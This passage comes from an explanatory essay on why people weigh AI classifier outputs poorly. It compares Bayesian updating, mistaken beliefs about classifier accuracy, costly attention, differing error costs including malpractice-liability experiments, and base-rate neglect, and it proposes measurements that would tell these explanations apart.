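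The method can exaggerate discrimination loss. Almost every case in these experiments was unique, and in their main calculations Guo and colleagues assumed that an ideal operator would have expected the actual outcome of each case. In the example above, such an operator would get all 200 answers right. The reliance loss would fall to zero, because the classifier happens to be right 120 times, and the discrimination loss would rise to 90%. Guo and colleagues also did a more cautious calculation that grouped similar cases together, and its results supported their conclusions.

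Even a real discrimination loss need not come from bad reasoning. The people in the experiments had to guess how often the classifier was right on each kind of case, whereas the ideal operator in these calculations knows it.

### Reasoning well from a wrong picture of the classifier

Although Agarwal and colleagues rule out Bayesian updating with correct beliefs, they leave open whether their radiologists updated wrongly or updated correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI behaves.

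Giving an alarm too little weight can look identical to updating correctly with a mistaken belief about the machine's accuracy. An alarm in the baggage example has a likelihood ratio of 18. A screener who gives it a weight of 0.26, the weight that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for radiologists, treats it as if the ratio were 18^0.26, or about 2.1. A Bayesian screener who believed that the machine flags 42% of clean bags instead of 5% would respond in the same way.

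General distrust does not seem to explain the radiologists' behaviour. In a survey at the end of the experiment, only 16% thought the AI inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. But a radiologist can consider an AI accurate without realising that it responds to the same shadows they do. They would then be mistaken about how much the AI's evidence overlaps with their own, and better accuracy figures would not correct that.

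In the mineral task, a mistaken belief about the classifier's accuracy should not have lasted. Participants' cutoffs would have suited someone who thought the classifier was right 78% of the time, when it was actually right 93% of the time. But they learned after every answer whether they had been correct, so they could work out whether the classifier had been correct. Someone who starts with an estimate of 78%, held about as firmly as if it came from ten observed cases, should raise it to 88% after 20 typical trials and to 92% after 100. The estimate would stay low only if the person held it much more firmly or didn't pay attention to the feedback.

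Rottman's study is a more direct test, because he judged physicians' updates by their own estimates of each test's accuracy. Wrong beliefs about the tests therefore cannot explain the low weights he found, although random error might. The Danish physicians read identical error rates for the AI and the dipstick and still responded less to the AI. They may not have believed the AI's figures, in which case they were again wrong about accuracy, even though they had been told the error rates.

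For patients, a wrong belief about the classifier is as harmful as wrong arithmetic, but the remedies differ. Information and feedback should help someone who misunderstands the classifier, while someone who cannot combine two pieces of evidence may need a program to do it.

### When the error rates are unknown

A more radical objection is that some experiments have no correct answer to depart from. Kovach and colleagues point out that when people do not know how a classifier produces its outputs, the Bayesian answer depends on what they assume about it. After an "Over 21" recommendation, participants in the age-guessing experiment acted as if the likelihood ratio were about 18 when their initial belief that the person was over 21 was 2.5%, and about 1.4 when it was 45%. Both responses could be Bayesian if participants assumed that the recommendation is much stronger evidence when a face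 looks very young. If people can make such assumptions, almost any change in belief is consistent with Bayes' theorem, except a change from complete certainty.

A Bayesian's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold after seeing the classifier's output. If a participant thinks there is a 2.5% chance that someone is over 21, and would raise that to 31.8% after an "Over 21" recommendation, they must expect that recommendation at most 8% of the time (2.5/31.8). The classifier gave it for 30% of the people who were under 21. Unless it rarely did so for those who looked youngest, such a participant would see "Over 21" far more often than they expected. They could notice this over 160 photographs without learning anyone's age.

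Researchers can also find mistakes without a benchmark by giving people the same information in two forms. Vicente and Matute's participants responded differently to "right 80% of the time" and "wrong 20% of the time", which was a mistake whatever they believed about AI.

The objection also applies only to experiments that withhold the error rates, so it does not cover the mineral task or the Danish study. In the age-guessing experiment itself, half of the participants received accuracy figures, and they behaved like the rest.

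### When attention is costly

The Bayesian benchmark does not account for effort. Economists call it "rational inattention" when someone gathers only as much information as is worth the effort. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) applies this idea to a person using a classifier.

In their model, a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The operator can look at the case as closely as they like, but pays a price λ for each unit of uncertainty removed, measured by entropy. The best policy is to look until reaching a fixed level of confidence:

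confidence = e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ))

At a price of 0.455, the operator stops looking once 90% confident. An operator whose starting belief is between 10% and 90% looks until the probability of the condition reaches either 10% or 90%. One who starts outside that range decides without looking, because the added certainty would not justify the effort. Time pressure or a second task raises the price, so the operator stops at a lower confidence.

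In the main version of the model, a negative output rules out the condition and a positive one makes it more likely. Suppose 300 of 6,000 cases have the condition, and the classifier gives a positive output for those 300 and for 700 others. The table shows what an operator with a price of 0.455 would do.

| | Without the classifier | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the operator looks at | 0 | 1,000 |
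| Misses | 300 | 75 |
| False positives | 0 | 25 |

Without the classifier, each case has a 5% probability of being positive, so the operator calls every case negative. A positive output raises that probability to 30%, which makes the case worth inspecting. Accuracy rises from 95% to 98.3%, but the operator works harder and sometimes calls a negative case positive, an error they never made before.

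Boyacı and colleagues prove that in this version the classifier never lowers expected accuracy or increases misses, though it can increase false positives. If a negative output only makes the condition less likely, misses can increase too, but accuracy still never falls. The classifier can either reduce or increase effort. If the condition has a 50% prior probability, a classifier whose positive outputs raise it to 80% would cut this operator's effort by about 70%. According to the 2020 working paper by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, the classifier increases effort when people are most constrained, such as by time pressure or multitasking.

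The effort of attention could explain why mammogram readers looked less at cancers when the AI wrongly indicated that there were none. It cannot explain why people do worse than the classifier they are using. In the model, an operator can always accept the output without effort, and looks at the case only if looking is better than accepting. Someone who wanted to save effort in the mineral task would have copied the labels and been more accurate.

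The model also fits the radiologists poorly. In the model, a classifier that leaves accuracy unchanged never increases effort. The radiologists' accuracy hardly changed, but they took about 4% longer with the AI. Some of that time presumably went on reading the predictions, which the model treats as effortless. Agarwal and colleagues also offered some randomly chosen radiologists the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy. A larger reward should make attention more worthwhile, but the results did not differ significantly between radiologists with and without the offer.

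### When operators and designers weigh errors differently

An operator can hold the right belief, reason correctly from it, and still act against the designer's wishes, because the two may disagree about how bad a miss is. In the baggage example, a search after an alarm is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 2.7 times as bad as a needless search. A screener who thinks a miss is only twice as bad would let the bag through, while a designer who thinks it is 50 times as bad would want the bag searched.

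This explanation best suits the field studies, such as the one in which, just before an election, judges more often followed recommendations to detain. It does not suit experiments in which people report probabilities or in which the researchers set the penalty for each error, as in the factory task. It also implies that each operator has a steady cutoff, but in the re-arrest experiment, where people gave both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction, Guo and colleagues report that no fixed rule connected the two.

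Legal liability is one reason an error may have different consequences for an operator than for a patient. *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, *Nature Health*, March 2026) reports an experiment in which 282 people acted as jurors in an invented case. A 50-year-old arrives at a hospital with signs of a stroke and needs a brain scan before receiving a drug that would make any bleeding worse. An AI flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleed. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

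In one version of the case, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. The lower rate is close to the one the researchers had found for cases without AI.

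The radiologist's conclusion and the harm were the same in both versions, so participants were judging the procedure. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warning that radiologists have reason not to disagree with AI and that this burdens patients with unnecessary follow-up.

The effect on an ideal operator's decisions may be modest. Suppose a miss becomes worse in proportion to the chance that jurors find fault, which is 41% higher after a single reading. If a miss was 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it becomes about 71 times as bad, and the probability at which the radiologist should act falls from 2.0% to 1.4%. For an operator with a d′ of 1.5, this lowers the cutoff by 0.23, far less than the alarm itself does. A radiologist who dreads a lawsuit may react more strongly.

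*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports how people judged a doctor who had chosen a dose of chemotherapy for a patient who later came to harm. An AI had recommended a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. The table rearranges the average ratings from 1,202 American adults by the dose the patient received. A rating of seven means the strongest agreement that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

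| Dose given | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor overruled the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The doctor received 0.42 points more for following the AI, whether the dose was standard or nonstandard. Among 248 German physicians, who might serve as court experts, following the AI made a significant difference only for the nonstandard dose.

Both experiments measure the opinions of people who read a short description online, and neither shows how a court would decide or whether doctors change their behaviour. If doctors do change their behaviour, fear of blame should make them follow a classifier's alarms more, which could explain some overreliance but not why operators so often give a good classifier too little weight.

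### Overreliance as base-rate neglect

Against those who defend operators, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues propose in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that overreliance is a form of base-rate neglect, and so a mistake in reasoning even when nobody can check whether the decision was right.

People can neglect the base rate in two ways, and both would lead them to trust an alarm far too much. They may assume, before seeing the output, that the condition is as likely to be present as absent. In the baggage example, they would then put the probability of a banned item after an alarm at 95% instead of 27%. Or they may give the hit rate as the answer, as people do in the mammogram problem.

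The account works for alarms about rare conditions, and it fits Rottman's finding that most physicians' estimates after a positive test were too high. It does not explain why people rely too much on the absence of an alarm. A screener who started from even odds would put the probability of a banned item at 9.5% when there was no alarm, when the correct figure is 0.2%, and would therefore search too many of these bags. Complacent screeners instead pass them all without looking. The account also does not fit the radiologists, who gave their own assessment nearly full weight and the AI's evidence too little.

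Mikhaylova and colleagues designed a prototype to counter the error, but report no experiment with it. The user first reads about a case and estimates the probability of the condition. The program then shows the AI's suggestion and its reliability, and updates the user's estimate with Bayes' theorem. A slider lets the user see how the result depends on their first estimate. This would make the base rate harder to forget, but the formula would double-count any evidence that both the user and the AI used.

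### Data that would separate the explanations

Most studies record only beliefs or only decisions, and each explanation can account for a wide range of either. The table lists further measurements that would help distinguish the explanations.

| Explanation | What to measure or vary | Result to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong picture of the classifier | Ask operators how often it errs, and how often it errs when they do | Their updates follow from their own figures |
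| Costly attention | Vary the reward for accuracy, and track time and gaze | They look more closely for a larger reward, and are never less accurate than the output alone |
| Different costs | Ask for a probability and a decision in every case | Their probabilities match the benchmark, and one steady cutoff explains their decisions |
| Base-rate neglect | Use the same classifier at base rates of 2% and 50% | They overestimate after alarms at 2% but not at 50% |

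If operators knew the error rates and the overlap, had a good reason to try, and still reported the wrong probabilities, faulty updating would be the most likely explanation. The Danish study comes closest to meeting these conditions, since it gave physicians the error rates and told some of them the overlap. But it did not ask what error rates the physicians believed after reading the official ones, so it does not show whether they doubted the AI or misjudged what its result meant.
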